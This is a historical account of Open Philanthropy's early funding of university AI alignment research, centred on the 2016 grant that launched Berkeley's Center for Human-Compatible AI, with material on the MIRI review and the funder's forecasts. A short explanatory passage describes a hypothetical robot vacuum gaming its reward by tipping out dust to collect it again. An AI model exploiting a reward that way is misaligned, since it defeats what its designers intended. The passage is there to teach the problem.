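# Open Philanthropy's early university grants for AI alignment, 2016 to 2019: Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the grants that followed

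## The funder, the field in 2015 and how academic research is paid for

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, began funding university research on AI safety in the mid-2010s. AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious unintended harm, and alignment is the part of it that tries to make a system pursue what its designers or users intend. Few professors worked on either subject at the time. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 to launch the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. By the end of 2019 it had also funded alignment research at Stanford, in Montreal and by several other Berkeley professors, and had supported a group of doctoral students. Much of this was field-building, which is spending meant to enlarge and improve a research community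 and not only to buy particular results.

### The funder

Most of the money came from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. The couple set up a foundation called Good Ventures. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre, that they decided to work with GiveWell, a group that researches charities, instead of hiring their own foundation staff. Open Philanthropy grew out of that partnership. According to GiveWell (2017), it became an independent organisation in June 2017, after the Berkeley grant was made.

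The founders chose the name in 2014, partly to signal unusual openness, and in the early years staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts. The pages on the early grants therefore record the staff's doubts and mistakes as well as their hopes. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director wrote that for most of its history it had worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" and that it now advised many donors.

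Open Philanthropy "recommends" grants because another body usually pays them. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the current procedure. A staff member finds a candidate, investigates it (usually for four to six months if the commitment is complex or multi-year) and writes up the case for senior colleagues. If they approve, the organisation sends a formal recommendation to a legal entity that holds money, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which does its own legal checks and makes the final decision. More than 99.5% of the grants that passed the first approval went on to receive money. The recommending and paying sides also overlap. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* shows that Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs the grant investigators, and that Moskovitz sits on it.

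By default, Open Philanthropy does not require formal written reports from grantees. Its staff check in by phone or form, commonly every six months. Public evidence of what a grant paid for therefore comes largely from acknowledgements in papers and whatever else the recipients choose to publish.

### Who worked on AI safety in 2015

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the most detailed argument that advanced AI might escape human control, in 2014. The institutes that took the argument seriously were small. Open Philanthropy's early survey of the subject, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed five. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had revenue of $1,237,557 in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had a budget of about £700,000 in 2013. The other three were too new to have a published figure: the Centre for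 the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute in Boston, and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The Oxford, Cambridge and Boston institutes also split their work among several threats to humanity.

Expertise was scarcer than money. MIRI worked mainly in mathematics, formal logic and formal philosophy, which were not closely tied to machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs improve at a task by finding patterns in data. AI was advancing through machine learning, but Open Philanthropy's staff concluded that very little of the attention to the risks of advanced AI came from people with substantial expertise in it. Industry, meanwhile, was spending heavily. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, noted that Google had bought the laboratory DeepMind for $500 million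 and that OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, used the same post to announce that AI risk would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy in 2016. He also introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and estimated at least a 10% chance of it within 20 years. He relied heavily on three technical advisors, the machine learning researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were early in their careers and close friends of his, and he acknowledged the danger of depending on such an unrepresentative group.

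The staff had also looked for good arguments against working on the problem and found most of them unconvincing. Critics tended to attack the idea of conscious machines with hostile emotions, whereas Bostrom and Russell worried about a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified objective. The staff took more seriously the concern that, if dangerous systems were decades away, later researchers with a clearer view of them might make the early work redundant, which they called a substantial risk. They went ahead partly because some dangers might arrive sooner, and partly because a mature research community takes years to grow.

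### The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals

The Future of Life Institute, then an all-volunteer organisation, ran the first formal grant competition in this field. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", which many prominent AI researchers signed. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for a research programme, about $6 million of it for a first round. The institute opened the call on January 22 and wanted initial proposals by March 1, according to its *Grants Timeline* (2015). Despite the short deadline, some 300 teams applied, asking for nearly $100 million in total.

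Howie Lempel, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with Amodei's help and judged that $6 million would not cover all the promising ones. Open Philanthropy eventually contributed $1,186,000, which it said allowed the institute to fund every proposal the review panel had rated among the strongest. Musk's money had to be paid out evenly, $2 million in each of three years, so using it for one-year projects would have left part of the later allotments unspent. Open Philanthropy's contribution solved this problem because it had no such condition.

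On July 1, 2015, the Future of Life Institute named 37 winning teams. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, put the total at about $7 million; the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. Only some of the work was alignment research in the narrow sense. Three teams, including one at Berkeley, planned to develop ways for machines to learn people's preferences by watching them. Others studied the economic effects of AI, human control of autonomous weapons, or how a system might explain its decisions.

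Open Philanthropy was pleased with the winners but less pleased with the grant terms. The institute capped overhead, the share of a grant that a university keeps for buildings and administration, at 15%, and it told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between rounds. Deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks that was driving progress in AI, ended up somewhat under-represented. Staff suspected that small budgets were part of the cause, but they never had the chance to ask the applicants who withdrew.

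### What the funder concluded in April 2017

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assessed the results about a year and a half into the projects. Daniel Dewey, by then the program officer for AI risk, thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. Eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. These recipients would probably have done similar work anyway. Dewey had little confidence in the individual ratings because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

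Open Philanthropy's own money accounted for an even smaller share of the outcome. About eight projects were below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute. Six of those had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. In 2015 Open Philanthropy's staff thought such projects were very unlikely to win money from the call without the grant, but two years later they acknowledged that the institute might have funded some of them by trimming other budgets. The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops across the whole programme, but Open Philanthropy's staff thought their contribution probably accounted for a small part of the programme's wider benefits. These are participants' judgements, since Dewey had helped to run the competition and the institute's staff read the assessment before publication.

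Three of the lessons apply to university grants. The staff were surprised that the average project received only around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. They had also become more worried about researchers who relabel their existing work as safety research and then carry on as before. Finally, they had come to think that academics such as Russell could have more influence on government funders than they had supposed. A program director at the National Science Foundation, the main US government funder of basic computer science, had approached Russell, who then urged the agency to include language similar to the institute's in one of its own calls. The assessment appeared eight months after the Berkeley grant, so it could inform only later grants.

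### How a professor's laboratory runs

A computer science laboratory is mostly a group of people. The professor who heads it, called the principal investigator, applies for grants, is responsible for the work and decides who does what. Doctoral students, who typically stay for roughly five years, do much of the daily research. Postdocs, researchers who have recently finished a doctorate, join on short contracts and often supervise the students. In the United States the university normally pays the professor's salary during the academic year, while most students and postdocs depend on grants, fellowships or teaching work.

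The Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) lists the costs its grants could cover, which give a fair picture of where research money goes. The grants could cover pay and benefits for students, postdocs and other researchers. They could also cover summer salary for professors, because American academic contracts often cover only nine months, and "teaching buyout", a payment that releases a professor from a course to do research. Most of the other allowed costs were for travel, computers, workshops and overhead. The money goes to the university, whose administrators pass it on to the principal investigator.

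Of everything a grant pays for, student funding has the most influence on what a laboratory studies. A professor can write a paper on alignment without a grant, but cannot easily put three students on it for four years. A student whose stipend comes from a computer vision grant works on computer vision. The funder's influence can last for decades, because some of these students become professors and train students of their own. The sums are modest by the standards of industry. If a student costs more than $60,000 a year, the $5.5 million for Berkeley would cover at most about 90 years of student work, even if all of it were spent on students.

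The same arrangement makes a grant's effect hard to measure. Suppose a professor already has a student working on the reliability of statistical methods. The professor can use a safety grant to pay that student's stipend and spend the old money on something unrelated. The number of safety papers then grows, although nobody has changed subject. The Future of Life Institute called this "fishing for money" and threatened to refuse or end such grants. But relabelled work can be hard for outsiders to distinguish from new work, particularly when the professor's earlier interests were close to the funder's.

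### Reward functions and objectives that go wrong

Much of the research these grants supported starts from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. At each step the system takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns those numbers. Training searches for the behaviour with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards a little less. Anything the designers wanted but left out of the reward function has no effect on the search.

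Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner wants a clean floor, but the designers award the robot one point for every gram of dust that enters its bin. In a room with 20 grams of dust, the robot earns 20 points for cleaning once, and another 20 each time it tips its bin onto the carpet and collects the dust again. If the robot discovers this trick during training, the training will reinforce it. A penalty for emptying the bin indoors would prevent this trick but not others, such as knocking over a plant pot to collect the soil.

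This is objective misspecification, a gap between the objective written into a system and what its designers wanted. The robot followed its objective as written, and a more capable learner would only find the trick sooner. Bostrom and Russell feared the same failure in far more powerful systems, where the side effects could be much more extensive. Open Philanthropy added in its early survey that machine learning had made much more progress at acquiring knowledge than at acquiring appropriate goals.

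One response is to have the machine work out the objective from people's behaviour, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Other work deals with failures that occur even when the objective is right. A vacuum cleaner that was trained only on bare wood and gets stuck on a thick rug lacks robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions differ from those in training.

### The university grants before 2020

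The Berkeley grant was Open Philanthropy's largest in the field at the time, as *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported in September 2016. For 2018 and 2019, *Timeline of AI safety* records two classes of the AI Fellowship, a programme for doctoral students, and two grants to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that hired staff to work with CHAI. The table includes those grants because they supported university research. It omits a July 2018 grant of $429,770 to the University of Oxford for work on the global politics of AI.

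Dates can differ by a month or two between records. The Future of Life Institute announced its winners on July 1, 2015, while Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* dates the foundation's contribution to August. Records give both May and July 2017 for the Montreal grant. A dash in the table means the amount is unconfirmed, and the length of a grant appears only where it is confirmed.

| Date | Recipient | Amount and length | Topic |
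|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley (Stuart Russell) | $5,555,550 | Launch of CHAI |
| 2017 | Stanford (Percy Liang) | — | Reliable machine learning |
| May or July 2017 | Yoshua Bengio's institute, Montreal | — | Alignment research |
| 2017 | UC Berkeley (Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan) | — | Alignment research, with robot experiments |
| May 2018 | AI Fellowship, seven fellows | — | Research relevant to AI risk |
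| 2018 and 2019 | UC Berkeley (Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar; Jacob Steinhardt) | — | AI safety research |
| January 2019 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for CHAI | $250,000 | Machine learning research engineers |
| May 2019 | AI Fellowship, eight fellows | $2,325,000 | Machine learning research |
| November 2019 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for CHAI | $705,000; one year for researchers' pay, two years for other support | Machine learning researchers and continued support for CHAI |

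## Why the funder chose senior professors

Open Philanthropy made its first big university grants to senior academics, Stuart Russell at Berkeley and then Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. Its other options included several small institutes that already worked on AI risk full-time, and Karnofsky believed some of them could use substantially more money.

No single document explains the choice. Karnofsky made the general case in May 2016, three months before the Berkeley grant. Daniel Dewey, the program officer, described the method in a 2017 talk, and in April 2017 his colleague Luke Muehlhauser published a study of how other fields had grown. The talk and the study show how the staff thought, but both appeared after Open Philanthropy had committed the Berkeley money.

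### Karnofsky's argument

Open Philanthropy chooses causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, meaning roughly the size of a problem, how little others are doing about it and how much a funder could achieve. Karnofsky based his argument about importance on his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He held that estimate with "moderate robustness", and an estimate of at least 1% with "high robustness". He thought the problem was already urgent, even on a 20-year timeline, because philanthropy often takes a very long time to produce results, especially when it supports the gradual growth of a field.

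When Karnofsky called work on AI risk neglected, he meant that it lacked people more than money. Mainstream machine learning researchers had expertise that the small institutes did not have, but their fields gave them little incentive, "culturally and institutionally", to think about such risks. Karnofsky wanted top researchers in AI and machine learning to take leading roles in the work, including the technical part. He also thought that a larger community could prove valuable even if its research in the meantime did not, although he expected the community to grow best if its members did good and plausibly useful work.

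Karnofsky then warned that if Open Philanthropy encouraged particular lines of research without enough input and support from leading researchers, it risked making people take the whole subject less seriously. He also worried that exaggerated press coverage might lead to premature regulation, and that researchers who opposed regulation might become hostile to any discussion of risk. A funder with these worries has an obvious reason to begin with people whom other researchers already respect. However, Karnofsky did not explicitly conclude that the money should go to senior professors first, and his list of likely grants included academic centres, calls for proposals, workshops, individual researchers and fellowships.

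To find out how such people would react, the staff approached AI researchers they did not know well, and tried especially hard to reach sceptics. By the time of the post they had requested 35 conversations and held 25. About three-quarters of those held were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest with students and junior researchers. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers had not thought much about the risks, and those with views seemed generally supportive.

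I would be easy to make too much of this.

A professor who has barely considered a subject has little reason to object when talking to a possible funder. A few prominent researchers whom the staff suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. The conversations were confidential, so outsiders cannot check the summary, and Karnofsky said that they had made the staff only slightly more optimistic. Still, the conversations suggest that many senior researchers had not engaged with the question, and a grant is more likely to change their work than that of a convinced opponent.

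Experts' silence had once put Karnofsky himself off the subject. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), which appeared about a week after the Berkeley announcement, lists AI risk as one of the three, and a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, traces the change. As late as 2012, he took MIRI's lack of impressive endorsements as a strong sign that computer scientists had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to voice. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he came to think that many researchers had no concrete reasons to dismiss the topic but were uninterested in it or avoided it "for fear of appearing unserious". The reception of Bostrom's book changed his mind most. Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that aligning a machine's objectives with human values was a real problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms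 weak. By early 2015, he had decided that no established academic field had the relevant expertise.

If a professional charity evaluator could mistake silence about the problem for refutation, a doctoral student choosing a thesis topic could too. A well-known professor who works openly on the problem makes that mistake less likely.

This could be read as a search for legitimacy, though the word does not appear in Karnofsky's May post, Dewey's talk or the Berkeley grant page. The closest wording is on the grant page, where Open Philanthropy (2016) hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. The staff put two more practical benefits ahead of that one. A centre would make it easier for interested researchers to learn about AI safety, and it might let those already committed spend more time on it.

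### Professors, students and workshops

Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, compared two possible futures. In one, transformative AI comes somewhat by surprise, and few people have spent their careers thinking about its long-term consequences. In the other, a professional community has existed for some time and its members have criticised one another's work. Dewey thought a good outcome was much more likely in the second. Since nobody can rerun history to see which grants help, he proposed tracking the growth of the field instead, which the staff could measure, though he was not certain that growth was the right goal.

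He described the practical difficulty as one of "chickens and eggs". A student who wants to write a thesis on alignment needs a professor to supervise it, but a professor cannot build a research group around alignment unless students want to join. Workshops help professors and students meet and settle which questions matter most, but professors and students are the people who organise them. A funder can get around this by paying for professors, students and workshops at the same time.

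A grant to a professor usually pays for students as well, so it covers two of the three parts. In 2017 this was still Open Philanthropy's main way of supporting students, as its doctoral fellowship was still only planned for the autumn. For the third part, the staff held a workshop for grantees and potential grantees and hoped to support more workshops at academic conferences. Conferences matter more than journals in machine learning, so a workshop at a major one introduces a new topic to people who might take it up.

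This plan suited alignment better than it suited Dewey's other concern, how governments and companies should respond to transformative AI. Machine learning departments already had people with the skills alignment research needs. He found no comparable academic home for strategy research, and he called the grants in that area scattered and experimental.

Doctorates take years, but Dewey argued that they were among the best responses even to a problem that could arrive within 20 years, because doctoral students already had many of the necessary skills and could start at once. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 10%. The dates support his argument for the first generation of students, since one who began in 2017 would finish in about 2022, 14 years before 2036. Students trained by that student would start to finish only around 2030.

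Dewey thought money alone would not be enough, because Open Philanthropy's research interests were "a little bit unusual" and hard to communicate. He favoured what he called relationship-based grants, in which staff spent a lot of time talking with professors and students about possible projects. Planning grants supported these conversations by paying for a researcher's time while a larger grant was under discussion. By 2017 he was finding it easier than expected to identify work that interested both sides.

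### How other fields grew

In May 2016, Karnofsky mentioned that the staff were looking for cases in which philanthropists had helped technical fields grow. Muehlhauser did much of that search. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced its grant on August 29, 2016, more than seven months before Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* appeared. The staff therefore decided on the Berkeley grant before finishing this research. On the grant page, Open Philanthropy cited an "in-progress investigation" and an impression that new academic centres were very common in successful field-building efforts.

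That impression doesn't show how often centres succeed. Suppose nine of every ten fields that flourished had an early academic centre. If nine of every ten fields that withered also had one, a field with a centre would be no more likely to flourish than a field without one, and someone who studied only the successes would not notice this.

Muehlhauser's main conclusion was that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as fellowships, professorships, conferences and centres, and that these methods "often work". He gave no success rate and could not have calculated one from his sample. He chose cases largely because they resembled AI safety as the staff saw it in mid-2016, or because good histories existed, and he drew some candidates from an almanac of American philanthropy. Such sources probably favour efforts that produced results. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly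 and the other fields more quickly, and warned that his impressions of those other fields were more likely to be wrong.

Bioethics was nonetheless an encouraging example. From the 1960s, new procedures such as heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised ethical questions that the medical profession mostly did not want to spend time on. The Rockefeller Foundation gave substantial initial funding to the Hastings Center, the first major institute in the field. The Kennedy Foundation paid to create a second in 1971, and within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools required one in medical ethics or bioethics. Open Philanthropy estimated the early funding at about $10 million to $20 million from the late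 1960s through the 1970s. Muehlhauser's reading suggested that the field would have grown much more slowly without philanthropists, though he thought the funders had been lucky.

The bioethics example supports paying for centres, but it is weak support for starting with a field's leading insiders. Many early bioethicists were theologians and philosophers who took over a subject that doctors had neglected, and they annoyed many doctors by doing so. A funder who copied bioethics closely might have backed outsiders such as MIRI and waited for them to become the recognised experts on AI safety.

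Law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, is a closer precedent for Berkeley. Muehlhauser relied on a history of it by Steven Teles. In the early 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation began to fund programmes at elite American law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had established the subject, other schools felt pressure to keep up, and Olin-funded programmes followed at eight more universities between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the subject from 1985 to 1989. The prestige of the first schools seems to have reduced the amount of money needed to spread the subject. Yet Teles also concluded that significant change in the conservative legal movement came from new organisations, and that older ones changed much later, if at all. A new centre under an established professor combines some features of new and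 old organisations.

Muehlhauser's two examples of weak growth, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, match Karnofsky's warning more closely. Cryonics preserves people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build objects by using tiny machines to place atoms precisely. Advocates of both sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and they spoke dismissively of scientists in the neighbouring fields of cryobiology and chemistry. The scientists pushed back. According to a history by a cryonicist, who may be biased, cryobiologists changed the bylaws of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative largely excluded Eric Drexler, the founder of molecular nanotechnology,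 and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

Open Philanthropy did not claim that these quarrels had held back either field. Muehlhauser acknowledged that doubts about whether the technologies could work might fully explain the fields' lack of progress, in which case avoiding the quarrels would not have helped. Still, a funder that already planned to support machine learning researchers had little to lose by staying on good terms with them.

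### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Open Philanthropy also funded the best-known outsider, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It awarded MIRI $500,000 in August 2016, the same month as the Berkeley grant (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2016). MIRI (2016) called it the institute's largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy's staff had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it because they had strong reservations about MIRI's research.

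They had examined that research in unusual depth. MIRI submitted five recent results from its "agent foundations" programme, a highly theoretical attempt to work out how a reliable artificial agent should reason. Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that take too much computation to check, such as a claim about a very distant digit of pi. Two technical advisors read each of the four written papers, and seven computer science professors and one graduate student provided outside reviews. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisors then met for a full day to compare impressions.

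Reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with one notable exception among the papers. The advisors' discussion suggested that the five results together were what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. There was also a strong consensus among the advisors that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. Paul Christiano, the advisor who had thought about such problems longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

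Open Philanthropy also worried about MIRI's limited contact with mainstream academia and its lack of practical experience in machine learning. The staff believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" way of communicating had often made AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid of being associated with it. Muehlhauser had described a similar effect in cryonics, but here the staff thought they could see it happening in the field they wanted to build.

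Open Philanthropy gave MIRI money anyway, partly because it did not fully trust its own verdict. MIRI had written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others did, and its pessimism about standard safety measures added variety to the field. MIRI's staff had also spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy chose the amount partly as a signal, making it similar to what its own staff expected to recommend for strong academic grantees, though not the very strongest.

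In October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended giving MIRI $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). The main new evidence was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for handling logical uncertainty. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher generally regarded in the field as outstanding. The staff were still sceptical of most of the advisors' arguments, but they now thought it more plausible that the research could be extremely valuable. They had also made more grants in the area by then, and worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement.

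So the opinion of a respected mainstream researcher helped even a grantee outside academia. The new grant was $1.25 million a year, slightly more than the average of $1.1 million a year that Berkeley received under its five-year grant. In February 2019 a separate committee backed a further $2,652,500 over two years, as Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records. The funder preferred professors because of its view about how to build a field, but it still gave a large amount to people who worked outside universities.

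### Objections and the replies available at the time

By April 2017, when they assessed the Future of Life Institute's grants, Open Philanthropy's staff had become more worried about researchers who relabel existing work as AI safety. Their best safeguard was spending time with professors before making a large grant, since a long conversation gives a better idea of someone's plans than a written proposal. But conversation cannot rule out relabeling. After the workshop for grantees, Dewey was pleased that participants were exploring ideas "closely related" to their earlier fields from an angle nearer to alignment. That description would fit a professor who had changed direction slightly or one who had mainly changed vocabulary, and only their students' later work would show the difference.

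Choosing researchers for their prestige may also mean passing over people with more relevant expertise. In his account of how he changed his mind, Karnofsky wrote that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about these risks than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI. None of them led a mainstream machine learning laboratory. Open Philanthropy described several discussions with Russell before the August 2016 grant to Berkeley, but no review of his papers like the one MIRI went through for its own grant that month. Russell's reputation presumably made such a review seem less necessary.

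The staff could defend the choice of Russell on more than prestige, because they considered him more focused on the risks that concerned them than any comparably senior mainstream academic they knew of. That is a good defence of his grant, but it does not extend easily to the professors who came after him, since the staff knew of no one else that senior who was as focused on those risks. The argument for the later professors had to rest on skill. The staff and their advisors suspected that safety research would be most useful when closely tied to the latest machine learning, and MIRI had little experience of that.

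Open Philanthropy funded universities even though it guessed, on the MIRI page, that safety researchers would probably do more good at places such as the top AI laboratories. In 2016 it was still unclear what safety work those laboratories would produce, and new researchers trained at universities. Open Philanthropy could also support both, and by the time of his talk, Dewey could point to a partnership with OpenAI.

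Karnofsky himself raised the objection that the funder might be in an "echo chamber", with its closest advisors and the effective altruism community reinforcing its views. The social ties were close. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) disclosed that Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision to fund the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Dewey, who helped to run it and later joined Open Philanthropy. MIRI's executive director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. His predecessor, Muehlhauser, later wrote the study of how fields grow.

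In response, the staff could cite their conversations with sceptics and their decision to give MIRI much less than it could have used, despite the friendships. Professors with reputations of their own could also bring in outside opinions, although a funder that picks the professor who agrees with it most will hear fewer of them. The outside check was weakest on whether research was relevant to the dangers of advanced AI. In the MIRI review, Open Philanthropy relied on its own staff and technical advisors for that judgment, and commissioned the eight external reviewers to help judge how much progress the institute had made.

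## The 2016 grant that launched the Berkeley center

The $5,555,550 grant to UC Berkeley covered five years. Russell was to lead the new center, and Open Philanthropy named seven other professors as co-investigators and collaborators. The computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths were also at Berkeley. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern taught computer science at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja taught it at the University of Michigan. Dragan was still an assistant professor, the lowest rank on the American tenure track. By the end of 2019, both she and Abbeel had shared in other Open Philanthropy grants.

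### The research topics and the choice of Russell

Open Philanthropy listed four topics that the centre "may focus on", which left the professors free to change direction. One was value alignment, which means getting a machine to pursue what people value. The suggested method was inverse reinforcement learning from sources such as text and video, so that a machine might learn about people's preferences from films as well as from watching someone at work.

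Another topic was how to write an objective that refers to concepts like health and death, which machines can only partly observe and people have only partly defined. A hospital system can measure a patient's temperature and blood pressure but not health itself, and families sometimes disagree with doctors about whether a patient with a beating heart but no brain activity has died.

The centre might also study the structure of human values, given that people are inconsistent and have a limited ability to calculate. For example, someone who drives home by a slow route may not know about the faster one, so a machine could be wrong to infer that they prefer slow roads. The remaining topic was more philosophical and covered what an ideal system of values would look like, how to weigh one person's interests against another's, and whether values stay stable over long periods. Psychology and philosophy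 bear on these questions as much as machine learning, which may help explain why a psychologist was among the investigators.

Open Philanthropy valued Russell's focus on the risks of advanced AI, his reputation among other researchers, and his skill as a communicator. He was already reaching most AI students through *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) reports that almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries used it.

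The staff thought long-term funding would make it easier for Russell to recruit. A professor with money for only one year takes a risk with every doctoral student he admits. Russell also planned to use the money for recruiting. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) quoted him as hoping to find "some excellent PhD students and postdocs" and to start training the researchers who would continue the work.

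### The budget and Russell's other funding

Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Spread evenly, the grant provided about $1.11 million a year, which was 56% to 74% of the first-year estimate and 16% of the later one. Russell therefore needed other donors for the centre to grow as he hoped.

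Russell already had some funding for his own research and his students. Open Philanthropy listed about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and about $280,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military. It also listed $1.5 million over ten years, or $150,000 a year, from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell had already committed most of this money or soon would.

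Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for an "Expedition" grant, worth roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. That award would have provided at most about $1 million a year, slightly less than Open Philanthropy's grant. Final proposals were not due until January 2017, a decision would take at least a few more months, and competition was severe. Open Philanthropy chose its amount without waiting for the result.

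### Would the centre have existed anyway?

Open Philanthropy believed that Russell would announce a centre like this only if he received substantial new funding. The staff also knew of no other funder who would consider providing it soon. If both beliefs were right, there would have been no centre in 2016 without the grant.

The first belief is plausible, because Russell's uncommitted money would not have paid for much. But the information presumably came from Russell, and a professor asking for a grant has an obvious interest in saying the project depends on it. The second belief is less convincing over a longer period. Russell might have launched a similar centre in 2017 or 2018 if the National Science Foundation had approved the application, and growing public concern about AI in those years could have attracted other donors. The grant probably brought the centre forward by at least a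 year, but it is much harder to say whether the centre would never have existed without it.

The claim also concerned only the centre. Russell's research on alignment had begun earlier with money from the Future of Life Institute, and he told the institute at the launch that this work was "already leading to some surprising new ideas". Conn's example was a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now usually called the assistance game, which became the basis of the centre's research. The paper was already out when the centre opened, so the grant cannot have paid for it.

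The grant's effect is therefore more likely to show in the number of people who later worked on such ideas. Russell reported that by September 2020 CHAI had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated professors, roughly 25 doctoral students and a staff of five, with branches at Michigan and Cornell. At a low estimate of $60,000 a year each, the students alone would have cost $1.5 million a year, more than the grant's annual average, so other sources must have supported some of them. Russell described CHAI's primary support as gifts from organisations and individuals.

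### The forecast

According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, staff began attaching numerical forecasts to their decisions in early 2016 so they could check their judgement later. For the Berkeley grant, they recorded a 50% chance that two years later the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field, in the view of at least one of Open Philanthropy's relevant technical advisors.

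The spending target was nearly twice the grant's annual average, so CHAI would have to raise other money or spend the grant quickly. The reputation target was easier because it required only one advisor's good opinion. Since both conditions had to hold, a 50% forecast implies more confidence in each one. If the staff had thought the two were equally likely and independent, they would have given each about a 71% chance.

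There appears to be no public record of how the forecast turned out. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) explained that staff usually score a forecast as true or false when they consider renewing the grant, and that the person who made the forecast typically scores it. By March 2022, they had scored 743 of the 1,345 predictions that were ready to be scored. Prieto published the overall results and a few anonymous examples, but no list of grants with their scores.

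The indirect evidence is fairly favourable. An outside estimate, drawing on financial details that CHAI had shared, put its 2019 budget at around $3 million. This suggests that annual spending was at or near $2 million in August 2018, when the forecast came due, though a budget for the following year can't confirm it. Open Philanthropy also kept adding money and eventually renewed the grant at about twice the annual rate, which would have been odd if all its advisors had thought poorly of the centre.

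Even a published score would be weak evidence of the staff's skill at forecasting. Open Philanthropy measures accuracy with the Brier score, which for a single forecast is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The outcome itself would be more useful as evidence of whether CHAI had grown as fast as its funder hoped.

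### What the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative could do

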